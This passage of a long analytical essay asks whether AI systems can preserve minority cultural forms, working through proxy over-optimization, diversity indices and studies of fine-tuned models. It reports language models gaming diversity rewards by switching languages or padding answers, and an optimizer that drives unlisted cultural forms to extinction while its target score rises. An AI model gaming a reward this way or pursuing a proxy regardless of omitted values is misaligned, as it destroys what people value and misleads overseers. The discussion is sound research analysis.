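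Instead of using the snapshot, a designer could have the AI follow the chain of teaching, so that whatever practitioners pass on counts as the form. But then the form can disappear gradually. If each generation of Lower Sorbian speakers replaced a fifth of the vocabulary with German, only about a third of the original words would remain after five generations (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even though no generation had abandoned the language. The AI would need a rule for when a changed form stops being the same one. Appiah doesn't need such a rule because he doesn't mind if a form eventually becomes a different one.

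### Lock-in without a plan

A snapshot can also form without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and learn them again from those people. For example, a chatbot might pick up from a few websites that funazushi must ferment for exactly a year. Cooks who consult it would repeat the claim online, and the next version of the chatbot would be trained on more text that supports it.

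Their mathematical model has one AI and a number of users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes measurements of their own and also hears the AI's estimate, which pools what all the users believe. The users treat this estimate as independent evidence, although their own beliefs went into it, so they count the same evidence twice. With *N* − 1 users, an AI that gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and users who give the AI's a weight of λ₂, everyone eventually reaches the truth if

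(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1.

When the number of users multiplied by the two trust weights exceeds 1, repeated evidence outgrows fresh evidence and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust less as groups grow, so a huge number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which argued about four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy acted as an authority, but got all its views from the group. On every topic, the copies converged near one end of the range of opinion. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they started out split into two camps and were almost unanimous after 200 rounds. Copies of one model may well agree more readily than people do, so the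 simulation mostly illustrates the mechanism.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with older ChatGPT models over a year. They sorted the concepts in the conversations into a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in it. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. On this measure, users' messages became less diverse over time with GPT-4 and more diverse with GPT-3.5.

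The main finding is that diversity turned downward at all three of the site's switches to a new version of a model that could be studied. When the most active 1 per cent of users were checked individually, updates went with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occur. A new version might answer differently or suit different tasks, which could cause a drop without any loop. Concepts in chats are also not dishes or games, and there is no true way to cure a fish that a group could fail to find. The study is therefore weak evidence about culture, but it does raise a problem for leaving cultures alone. Appiah expects cultures to renew themselves through conversations across cultural boundaries. If people increasingly talk to a machine that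 repeats what they already think, cultures may mix less than he hopes, even if nobody tries to preserve them.

### Practices that hurt people

Chinese families bound girls' feet for about a thousand years, and campaigners largely ended the practice within a generation. Appiah remarks that a cultural preservationist would have to count foot-binding's uniqueness to China as a point in its favour.

Weitzman's rule for Noah's Ark can make rescuing a harmful practice more urgent as the campaign against it becomes more effective. Suppose a planner in 1915 gives foot-binding 9 for distinctiveness and −5 for direct value, because it cripples women. Reformers are about to wipe it out, so a rescue project would raise its chance of survival by 0.5, at a cost of 1. Its priority is (9 − 5) × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 2.0, twice that of the invented ball game.

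Commenters debated this under *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, a 2022 LessWrong post about whose values an AI should follow when people disagree. One wanted AI that would "protect every culture from every other culture". Another asked whether that included Sparta and the Aztecs, and whether wanting to stop human sacrifice is colonialism. The first commenter replied that individuals count as cultures too, so large groups may have to protect individuals from the groups they live in. The commenter added that an AI should look for the smallest change that makes a culture friendlier to others while keeping it distinct.

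Counting each person as a culture is an odd way to reach Appiah's view that individuals come first, especially since the commenter also counted bacteria. The idea of making the smallest edit that removes the harm is more useful. Archaeologists connect some ancient versions of the Mesoamerican ballgame with human sacrifice, but the children in Sinaloa play ulama, a modern version, without it. Foot-binding has no harmless version, because binding the feet is what causes the harm.

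Cohen's answer to such cases is that injustice has no value to conserve. An AI should therefore not protect a practice that does serious harm, however distinctive the practice is, just as it should not publish a ceremony if consent is refused. The AI could still help a museum explain foot-binding, since a record of the practice hurts nobody.

Somebody has to decide what counts as serious harm, and colonial governments were very confident in their own judgment. The Spanish, for example, banned the ballgame itself. Another commenter on the post proposed using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other human rights law as the limit. That limit is already written down, but Kymlicka reports that many critics see human rights as a weapon of Western society against weaker ones. Dissent within a group is probably a better warning sign than an outsider's disgust. *Cultural Dissent* mentions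 Pueblo Indians who denounced their tribal leaders' rules as sexist, and an AI that listened only to the leaders would have protected those rules. Silence is harder to interpret because the people a practice hurts most may be the least able to complain.

### Leaving it to cheap production

A milder claim, which avoids most of these arguments, is that AI will make niche forms so cheap to produce, and so easy for their few admirers to find, that they will survive without any special objective to preserve them. A small team could use AI to subtitle a Gaelic drama or edit an ulama coaching video, and a recommendation system could find the thousand people in the world who want it.

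Local colour sometimes sells in global markets. OpenMind describes the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's argument that globalisation shifted detective fiction away from London and Los Angeles towards places like Ystad, the small Swedish town where Henning Mankell set his Wallander novels. Mankell's foreign readers wanted stories about Ystad, but they mostly bought translations, and hardly any of them learned Swedish.

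Cheap production also helps only with what a computer can produce. It lowers the cost of a script but doesn't put carp in the lake or provide opponents for a girl with a rubber ball. Personalisation may not solve the problem either. Qiu and colleagues argue that it only replaces one echo chamber that everybody shares with a smaller one for each user. A system that learns from what people already watch may serve Gaelic speakers very well but never show Gaelic to anyone else. Streaming and music data can help to show whether that happens.

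Supporters of the claim would also need figures on who takes up a cultural form, such as how many people under 30 can make the dish, play the game or speak the language. They would have to compare communities that adopted the cheap tools with similar ones that did not. They would also have to wait for a new generation, since a channel can keep its older audience for years after children stop learning its language. If the number of Gaelic programmes tripled but the number of children learning Gaelic kept falling, the claim would have failed for Gaelic, even if the programmes drew many viewers.

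## Does an explicit target still protect rare forms when an AI pursues it hard?

Supporters of a written target accept that it will have gaps, and say that people can fill them later. The damage a gap does in the meantime depends on how hard the AI pursues the rest of the target. An AI that occasionally suggests more Gaelic television will hardly affect a fish dish that the target omits, but one that searches every budget, lease and school timetable for another hour of Gaelic might take money, premises or lesson time that the dish needs.

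### Forms that the target leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute leaves less for the rest. Each attribute has a minimum value. People give the AI a proxy that covers only some of the attributes and rises whenever one of those rises. The AI then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

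Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor, even though nothing in the proxy counts against it. Suppose the world had settled while a missing attribute, say a fish dish, was still above its floor. The AI could take a little away from the dish and use the freed resources for something the proxy covers. That would raise the proxy, so the world could not have settled.

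Imagine a country with a small language, a television channel, a ball game and a fish dish. Each has a level of at least zero, the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, and the value of the country's culture is the sum of the levels. Because of the squares, each further step costs more than the last. Raising a level from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The target mentions only the language and the channel, which start at 1, while the game and the dish start at 7. The AI might raise the language and the channel together, like this:

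| Language | Channel | Game | Dish | Target's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early steps are real improvements, because the language and the channel were in poor condition and easy to help. Total value peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. The AI continues past that point because the target's score is still rising. By the fourth row the total has fallen back to its starting value, so an official who checked only the total would think nothing had changed. In the last row the game and the dish no longer exist.

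Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same constraint to describe a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is even harder. As the system optimizes this proxy, total value rises, levels off and then falls. Total value eventually falls with any other pair of attributes too, so adding diversity to the proxy isn't enough if another attribute is left out.

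A rare form can also disappear with little change in the total. Suppose there are 100 forms, each at level 1, under the same limit of 100, and the target mentions only 99 of them. Those 99 rise to about 1.005 each, the last one disappears, and total value falls only from 100 to 99.5. Grace hopes that small errors in a target might be small enough to live with. That would be true of the total here, but the people who practised the omitted form would lose all of it.

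Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under some further conditions, pursuing an incomplete proxy eventually makes total value as low as one likes. This theorem applies only if at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, and a cultural form can't fall below having no practitioners. The first theorem is therefore more worrying for niche forms.

### How far the model fits culture

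The theorem depends on the attributes competing for the same resources. Television programmes do compete, since nobody can spend the same evening on both a Gaelic drama and an English one, but Lower Sorbian lessons and Mexican ball games share neither teachers nor a budget. Some forms also support others. If a target included ulama but not the craft of making the balls, an AI that took resources away from the craft would lower its own score. The model excludes such cases because it assumes that more of one attribute always leaves less room for the others.

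The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the AI increases it as much as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine what happens when people relax these assumptions.

One remedy is to make the AI hold everything outside the proxy at its current level. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, if the proxy values the things it mentions as people do. In the example, though, this would stop the AI from doing anything. With the game and the dish fixed at 7, only 2 of the 100 units remain for the language and the channel, and keeping both at 1 is already the best use of them, so the country would stay at 16 and never reach 20. Nobody knows how to build such a restriction reliably either, because the AI would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

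Another remedy is to rewrite the proxy at regular intervals. At each review, people name the attributes where a little more of the shared resource would do the most good. In the example, these are the attributes at the lowest level, so the method favours neglected forms. People would name the language and the channel at first, and would stop once all four levels reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee an improvement only if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. If the AI might destroy resources for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

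The best results come from combining the two. At each review, people name only the neediest and the best-off attribute, and the AI leaves the others alone. In the example, they could start with the language and the game, whose levels of 1 and 7 would both become 5. The channel and the dish could come next. Total value would rise from 16 to 18 and then to 20, the highest possible.

This is a strong argument for regular reviews, but the model makes them look easier than they would be. In the model, the reviewers know the level of every attribute, but nobody knows this for a village craft without records. They can also reverse any mistake, whereas a language that loses its last speaker between reviews will probably not come back. A government that used this method should review the smallest forms most often, and might forbid the AI from letting any known form fall below a set number of practitioners.

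### Effective numbers of languages

A target could mention diversity itself instead of listing forms. The fish-curing village would then count even if nobody named it, as long as the AI could observe it.

Ecologists have a family of diversity indices, called Hill numbers, that use only the share of each species. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares, the Hill number of order *q* is

(*p*₁^*q* + *p*₂^*q* + …)^(1/(1 − *q*)).

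The result is an effective number, meaning the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. The order controls how much rare species count. At order 0 the formula counts the species. At order 2 it equals 1 ÷ (1 − *D*), where *D* is the measure used for the two valleys, the chance that two people picked at random eat different things. The formula is undefined at order 1, so ecologists use the value it approaches there, which is *e* raised to the entropy of the shares, −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

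Here are the results for a country with one large language and three small ones, and for three ways it might change:

| Shares of speakers | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| 98%, 1%, 1%, 0% | 3 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 90%, 9%, 1%, 0% | 3 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The index gives the same country four languages at order 0 and barely more than one at order 2. When a small language dies and its speakers join the large one, the index falls by 25 per cent at order 0 but only about 2 per cent at order 2. In the third row, one small language has died and another has grown to 9 per cent. The index at orders 1 and 2 is then higher than at the start, so an AI trying to raise it at either order would count the change as progress.

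Order 0 has a serious fault, though it is the obvious choice for anyone who cares about small languages. It counts a language with one elderly speaker as much as one with a million, so the index would not drop until that speaker died, and the AI would gain nothing by helping before then. Counting only languages that children are still learning would give an earlier warning.

An AI that maximised the index at order 1 or 2 would aim for the last row, which would require 72 per cent of the population to give up the large language for one of the small ones. A target with a modest upper limit, or with a ban on pressuring people to switch, would avoid this, but the index itself includes neither.

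### Four caricatures

Shares alone don't measure how similar two forms are. A region that registered one dumpling as twenty varieties would score 20 at order 0. Other indices therefore use the distance between forms, a measure of how different they are.

The simplest measure of diversity is the average pairwise distance, which is the average of the distances between every two items. Researchers use it widely to judge recommendations and generated images. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) shows that maximising it can produce clusters of identical items. Its example places 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit on each corner. It is only 0.71 when the points are spread evenly across the square, although most people would call that arrangement more diverse.

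With the points at the corners, each has three copies of itself at distance 0, eight points at distance 1 and four across the diagonal at distance 1.41, so the mean distance is (8 + 4 × 1.41) ÷ 15, or about 0.91.

If one side of the square is how salty a dish is and the other is how sour, the AI's ideal menu contains a completely bland dish, a purely salty one, a purely sour one, and one that is as salty and as sour as possible, each listed under four names. These dishes exaggerate the cuisine's flavours, and every dish in between is gone. Funazushi, which is salty and very sour, might keep a place near one corner, but the AI would have a reason to make it saltier and sourer than anyone likes.

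The index in *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the ranking. It is the average length of the links in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Sixteen points need 15 links. In the four piles, 12 links join copies and have length 0, and the other three have length 1, so the average is 0.20. In the even grid, every link has length 1/3, so the average is 0.33.

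Another flaw in both averages is that they can rise when a form dies. Suppose Lower and Upper Sorbian are 0.2 apart and each is 1 away from German. The average pairwise distance is (0.2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.73, and the average link is (0.2 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.6. If Lower Sorbian disappears, only the distance of 1 between Upper Sorbian and German remains, so both averages rise to 1 and an AI maximising either one would score higher. Adding up the distances instead of averaging them fixes this case, because the pairwise total falls from 2.2 to 1 and the total length of the links falls from 1.2 to 1.

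Xu and colleagues designed their index to compare AI systems with people. They had 18 language models each answer 223 World Values Survey questions as a Brazilian, a Chinese person, a Mexican, a Nigerian and a New Zealander. On a scale of 0 to 100, the most common human answers in those countries had a spanning-tree score of 39.37, and the most varied model scored 29.60. The average pairwise scores were 44.07 for people and 36.12 for the most varied model. How closely a model matched each country was almost unrelated to how much its five characters differed (correlation −0.12), so a high cultural alignment score would not have shown that variety was missing.

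They also found that random variation in a model's answers alone produced pairwise scores of about 7 to 15. The index can't distinguish that noise from a real difference between cultures, so a model could raise its score by answering at random. It seems safer to tell an AI to match the human score than to get the highest score it can.

A third well-known index, the Vendi score, applies the order-1 Hill formula to similarities. It takes a table of how similar every two items are, where 1 means identical, and divides the table by the number of items. In place of the shares, the formula uses the eigenvalues of the resulting table, which add up to 1 and describe how the variety is distributed over independent directions. Two unrelated dishes score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and score 1.75.

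Mironov and Prokhorenkova found a case where this sensible behaviour fails. They put three points on a circle, and when they moved one further from the other two, the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because the score counts independent directions, and points on opposite sides of a circle lie along the same line.

### Models that learned to raise the number

Chatbots have already produced clusters like the piles in the corners. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to recommend a city to travellers and sampled 100 recommendations. When they rewarded only quality, the model tended to repeat the same city. When they added a reward for the average pairwise distance between answers, two major cities dominated. The average can be high if the answers form two groups that are far apart,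 even if the answers within each group are identical.

They got the widest range of cities with a determinant, which measures the volume the answers span and falls to zero if two answers are identical. This is a small test on an artificial task, but it shows that the choice of index can change a trained model's output. The determinant isn't fully reliable either. In a three-item example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, making two items more alike raised it from 0.278 to 0.312.

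Models have also raised diversity scores without producing useful variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a model that earned a reward for varied four-word sequences while solving maths problems. It often switched to another language or commented on how hard the problem was. A model that inserted Lower Sorbian sentences into a proof would score well on such a measure without helping people who speak the language.

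In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), rewarding variety in all answers made them extremely long, and the model did worse on tests. Rewarding variety only in correct answers avoided this. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) similarly rewards variety in open-ended writing only when a reward model rates the answer highly enough, and it deducts points for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting faults.

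Unlike a maths answer, a dinner suggestion can't be marked right or wrong, so a reward model has to score its quality. If that model gives funazushi a low score, an answer suggesting it fails the quality check and gets no reward for variety, however unusual it is.

### Axioms for a better index

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three axioms for a sound diversity index. Monotonicity requires the index to rise if some distances between items grow and none shrink. Uniqueness requires it to rise if a new item replaces a duplicate. Continuity requires that slight changes in the distances not make the index jump.

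They reviewed 14 measures and found that none satisfied all three. Average pairwise distance fails uniqueness, as the piles in the corners show. The Vendi score fails both uniqueness and monotonicity, and *PLDiv* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, also lists it as failing monotonicity. The spanning-tree average wasn't in the review, but it also fails uniqueness. Four dishes at 0, 0, 1 and 1 on a sourness scale have an average link of 1/3, and so do four dishes at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

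Mironov and Prokhorenkova then constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms. One of them is the sum, over every group size from two items up, of the largest product of distances within any group of that size. A group with two identical items adds nothing, because the distance between them is zero. On the scale of sourness, the duplicated dishes score 1 and the evenly spaced ones score 1.24.

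Both measures are NP-hard to compute, so no known method stays fast as the collection grows. Checking every group of two or more dishes would take 65,519 checks for 16 dishes and more than 10³⁰ for 100. The paper suggests that such measures could still be used for a list of about 100 recommendations, but the world has thousands of languages.

The claim that no earlier measure passes is a little too strong. Dowden (2018), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, had already constructed measures to meet a similar list of axioms, for distances that behave like ordinary ones. The later review does not include these measures. Computing them directly from their definition also requires going through every subset.

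One of Dowden's axioms is that adding something new must raise the index, and this matters more for preservation than any of the three. Losing a form must therefore lower the index, which rules out the perverse result with Lower Sorbian. Mironov and Prokhorenkova don't consider this axiom because they keep the number of items fixed.

Dowden also tried an axiom that sounds just as reasonable. If two newcomers have the same total distance from the existing items, the one whose distances are more equal ranks higher. This contradicts the other axioms, so sensible intuitions about diversity can conflict, and a designer may have to give one up.

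The computing problem now has a partial solution. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, treat each item as a point in ordinary space, surround it with a solid of volume 1, and measure the total volume that the solids cover. Copies cover the same volume, close relatives overlap, and distant items each add almost 1. For two items at a distance *r*, the index is

1 + *r* ÷ √(*r*² + 4σ²),

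where σ is a scale that the user chooses. The index satisfies all three axioms, and adding a new item always raises it. A computer can calculate it exactly in up to three dimensions, and random sampling gives a close estimate in more. The general problem is still open, because some sets of distances do not fit into ordinary space.

This is probably the best of these indices for preservation. But someone still has to choose σ, much as they would the order of a Hill number. Two dishes at a distance of 1 count as 1.98 dishes if σ is 0.1 and as 1.45 if σ is 1. A planner who picked a large σ could treat Lower and Upper Sorbian as practically one language without saying so.

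Choosing what to fund is also hard to compute. *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard* (2026) proves that finding the most diverse group of a given size can be intractable when diversity is measured with an index from the economics of conservation. Planners can usually settle for an approximate answer. With an index like that of Ban and colleagues, in which each new item adds less as the collection grows, always picking the item that adds most guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible score.

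### Ulama and an invented game

A more basic problem is that even an index that satisfied every axiom would not distinguish traditional games from invented ones. Mironov and Prokhorenkova define a diversity index as a function only of the distances between items. If an AI replaced ulama with an invented game that was just as different from every other game, the index would stay the same. If the invented game were slightly more different, monotonicity would require the index to rise. An AI that maximised such an index would therefore have a reason to replace every traditional game with a more unusual one.

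This is the earlier worry about a taste for variety, expressed mathematically, and improving the formula will not remove it. The protection has to come from restricting which forms are counted. A designer could let the AI count only forms that people already practised on a given date and that somebody is still learning. The index would then help compare plans for keeping those forms, and the AI would gain nothing by inventing replacements. But this requires a list of existing forms, which naming diversity as the target was supposed to avoid.

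### Where the distances come from

All the distance-based indices take the distances as given. For texts, researchers usually calculate them from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two of these lists, treated as vectors, and is 1 if they point in the same direction.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Liu had earlier reported that conservative users of a Reddit forum began to write more alike after late 2022, while liberal users of a similar forum changed much less. To check this finding, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments from the same data and cut each one to its first ten words, then to longer extracts of up to 150 words. The average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words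 to 0.968 at 150. That rise was eight times the change in the original finding, even though the comments were the same.

They also replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed any link to politics or date, but the random comments still reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference disappeared.

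Cutting the comments from 150 words to ten tripled the distance between them, from 0.032 to 0.096, if distance is 1 minus similarity. An AI might raise a heritage database's diversity score the same way, by shortening every entry, without any change in what people cook or play. Makers of funazushi who wrote a fuller description of their dish might even lower the score.

The size of the problem depends on the embedding model. With one of the three that Liu and Shu tested, similarity stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length. They recommend comparing texts of similar length and always running the test with random replacements. A common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales the rest, can make things worse. It reversed a real effect in data from a well-known experiment on short stories.

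Even a perfect embedding compares only descriptions of the forms. If an outsider describes the ulama of two villages in the same words, the distance between them is zero, even when the players consider them different games.

### Letting people define the differences

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) proposes that the people affected should decide which differences matter. They name a set of features, and a scoring rule scores each text from 0 to 1 on how fully it shows each feature. The difference between two texts is the square root of the average squared gap between their scores.

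Suppose a factory starts making funazushi from imported fish. The household makers might name three features: the fish comes from the lake, it ferments in rice, and relatives teach the method at home. Their own dish scores 1, 1 and 1, while the factory's scores 0, 1 and 0, so the difference is √(2/3), or 0.82. A tourist board might care only that the dish is sour, smells strong and comes from Japan. Both versions score 1 on all three, so the difference is 0. If the factory put the households out of business, only the makers' measure would show a loss.

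This seems a better source of distances than embeddings, because players can say how two villages' versions of ulama differ. It also gives communities influence over the target without having to rank answers one pair at a time. But Rios-Sialer has tested it only on short love stories about a nurse, written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The features, which no community chose, were the nurse's gender and whether the couple were the same sex. Three other language models did the scoring.

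One proposed index is the order-1 Hill number, applied to each feature's share of the total score. Because the index is of order 1, a feature with a share of 1 per cent adds very little to it, even if a community has named that feature as important.

Rios-Sialer admits that the choice of features will always be opinionated and that it is unclear who should make it. Some minorities may also prefer to remain unnoticed, so the method needs their consent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also applies here, because features that nobody names are missing attributes. If nobody specified that the dish should be safe to eat, a system that optimized hard enough for lake fish and home teaching might sacrifice safety.

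### A test with hidden forms

None of these theorems and experiments covers a cultural form that people actually practise. A simulation could partly fill this gap. Researchers could model a region with 200 forms, using real records to estimate what each one needs and which forms help each other. They would deliberately leave 40 of the forms out of the target. An AI would then plan the region's cultural budget for 20 years, in separate runs with four different targets: a list of the other 160 forms, a Hill number, an average distance, and the index of Ban and colleagues with distances set by practitioners.

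The researchers would vary how hard the AI searched, for example by having it choose the best of 10 plans, then of 1,000, then of a million. Each time, they would count how many of the 40 hidden forms still had a teacher and a learner at the end. The theorem suggests that this number should fall as the search gets harder, even as the target's score rises. If it stayed about the same, competition for resources would matter less than it does in the model, and supporters of a written target could worry less about its gaps. Repeating the runs with yearly reviews would show whether the remedies work when the reviewers can see only some of the forms.

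The result would still depend on how much competition the researchers had built in, so they would also need a trial with real people. A broadcaster could give its recommendation system a target that named some small genres but not others, increase the target's weight in steps, and measure how much people watched the omitted genres. The trial would take months rather than decades, and the broadcaster could stop it if the audience for a small genre began to collapse. Its result would apply to dishes, games and languages only to the extent that they compete for time and money as programmes compete for viewing time.

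## Do trained models keep minority forms and views?

A chatbot with no written target for diversity still offers some dishes, games and opinions more readily than others because of its training. Anyone who would rather have an AI learn its aims from people than from a written target needs to know whether that training preserves minority views and practices. Researchers have mostly tested this with survey opinions and metaphors, which are easier to count than dishes or games.

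### Fine-tuning on survey answers

To make a model represent a country's people more faithfully, developers often fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested how this affects variety. They fine-tuned six open models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria and New Zealand. The 31 questions covered topics such as religion, elections and trust in foreigners.

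Each model then answered as 80 other people from each country. The prompt gave the person's country, region, sex, age, education, marital status and social class, and the researchers compared the model's answer with the real one. The alignment score is the average closeness of the two answers, from 0 to 100. On questions with a scale, a close answer gets partial credit, so an answer one step away on a four-step scale gets two thirds. The diversity score is the average difference between the answers a model gave for people from different countries.

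Alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points in every model, while diversity fell sharply. The table also shows how often each model picked the most common human answer and how many different options it used per question.

| | Diversity before | Diversity after | Most common answer, before | Most common answer, after | Options used before | Options used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 40.9% | 47.6% | 2.48 | 1.07 |
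| Llama-3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 40.8% | 57.7% | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 41.6% | 56.5% | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 40.6% | 55.6% | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 38.5% | 52.3% | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40.2% | 54.8% | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | | 50.0% | | 3.61 | |

The researchers trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian answers. Diversity again ended below 11 every time, and in Gemma it fell to 0.5.

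Zhang, Xu and Zhang take these scores to mean that a fine-tuned model has more than a 90 per cent chance of giving identical answers for people from very different cultures. That claim is too strong, because near misses get partial credit. Two answers one step apart on a four-point scale count as only a third of a full difference, so a diversity score of 10 could mean that 30 per cent of pairs differ by one step.

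They also conclude that the models anchor to the majority, but the evidence in the table is more mixed on this point. After fine-tuning, Gemma used 1.07 options per question, so it gave nearly everybody the same answer. That answer matched the most common human answer less than half the time. Three of the twelve fine-tuned runs picked the most common human answer less often than real people did.

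One question asked how much people trust those of another nationality. Most people (53.8 per cent) said they trust them somewhat. Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" every time, though only 26.9 per cent of people had chosen that answer. The researchers suggest that this answer is safe because it is close to most people's. But the majority answer would have scored higher, averaging about 0.79 of a mark against 0.74 for the models' answer. So fine-tuning can also suppress a majority view, even when giving that view would improve the score.

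With the full training data, alignment with the group of Nigerians whom the models represented worst fell in three models, by as much as 27 per cent, and rose in the other three. Without the American and Australian answers, it fell in all six. Zhang, Xu and Zhang describe the harm as affecting every model family, which is true only when those answers are excluded.

### A score that rewards a single answer

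Part of the trade-off between alignment and diversity is arithmetic. Suppose 60 per cent of people give one answer and 40 per cent another, and nothing in their descriptions distinguishes the two groups. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time, while one that gives each answer as often as people do agrees 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

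| | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 0.60 | 0 |
| Matches the 60–40 split | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The second model represents the population perfectly but gets the lower alignment score. In general, if a minority's share is *p*, a model that drops the minority's answer raises its alignment score by *p*(1 − 2*p*). The gain is largest, at 0.125, for a minority of 25 per cent. For a form with a share of 0.01 per cent, the gain is practically zero, so a developer can't use this kind of score to tell whether the model still offers the form.

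A score that compares shares would reverse the ranking. Bravansky and colleagues used such a score for GPT-4o, and theirs would give 1 to the model that matches the split and 0.60 to the other.

The human diversity score of 37.9 implies that two people from different countries score 62.1 for agreement with each other. A model could therefore reach an alignment score of about 62 by copying the answers of randomly chosen people from other countries. Mistral, which gained the most from fine-tuning, reached 69.9 in its second version, about 8 points higher.

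Zhang, Xu and Zhang used greedy decoding, which always outputs a model's most probable answer. Fine-tuning of this kind trains a model to predict each recorded answer, so if those answers split 60–40, the best prediction gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A well-trained model would therefore keep the minority view in its probabilities but give the majority answer every time under greedy decoding. The score can't distinguish this model from one that has lost the minority view.

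Chatbots usually answer with some randomness, so users might still see the minority view. An easy way to check would be to read off the probabilities or sample several answers for each person. Greedy decoding doesn't explain everything, though, because the models' answers still varied from person to person before fine-tuning, when decoding was also greedy.

### Fewer neurons

The researchers suspect a deeper cause, which is that training tends to produce low-rank solutions, where the network uses few independent directions to represent what it has learned. They suggest that the long first stage of training fixes most of these directions, so fine-tuning is confined to the narrow space that remains and drops the less prominent cultural differences.

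To look for this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and pooled them. In most runs, less than 10 per cent of the original model's pool remained after fine-tuning. The newly active neurons were too few to make up for the loss, numbering less than half of the original pool in most models and only a quarter in Qwen2.5.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang say that this does not prove a cause. It may well be a result, since a model that gives almost everyone the same answer would presumably need fewer neurons, whatever made it answer that way. Counting active neurons is also only a rough measure of rank. A better test would be to fine-tune the same model with more or fewer directions available to the training and see whether diversity changes.

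None of the six models is large, and none of the 31 questions is about food or sport. Nearly all the training examples came from questions with two to four options, so even the least popular answer was listed. Somebody who asks what to cook doesn't list funazushi as an option, so a model has to produce the dish without that prompt. A survey of values can show that fine-tuning narrows a model's choice among listed answers, but not whether the model will suggest a niche dish that isn't listed.

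### What happens when the options change places

Survey scores can also change for reasons unrelated to culture. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its wording. These format changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation among the average answers of the survey's 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

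They also told the models to answer as people from each country. With a prompt taken from earlier research, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from real people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt tuned on half of the questions reduced this to about twice as far, so a country's answers were still closer, on average, to another country's than to the models' imitation of them.

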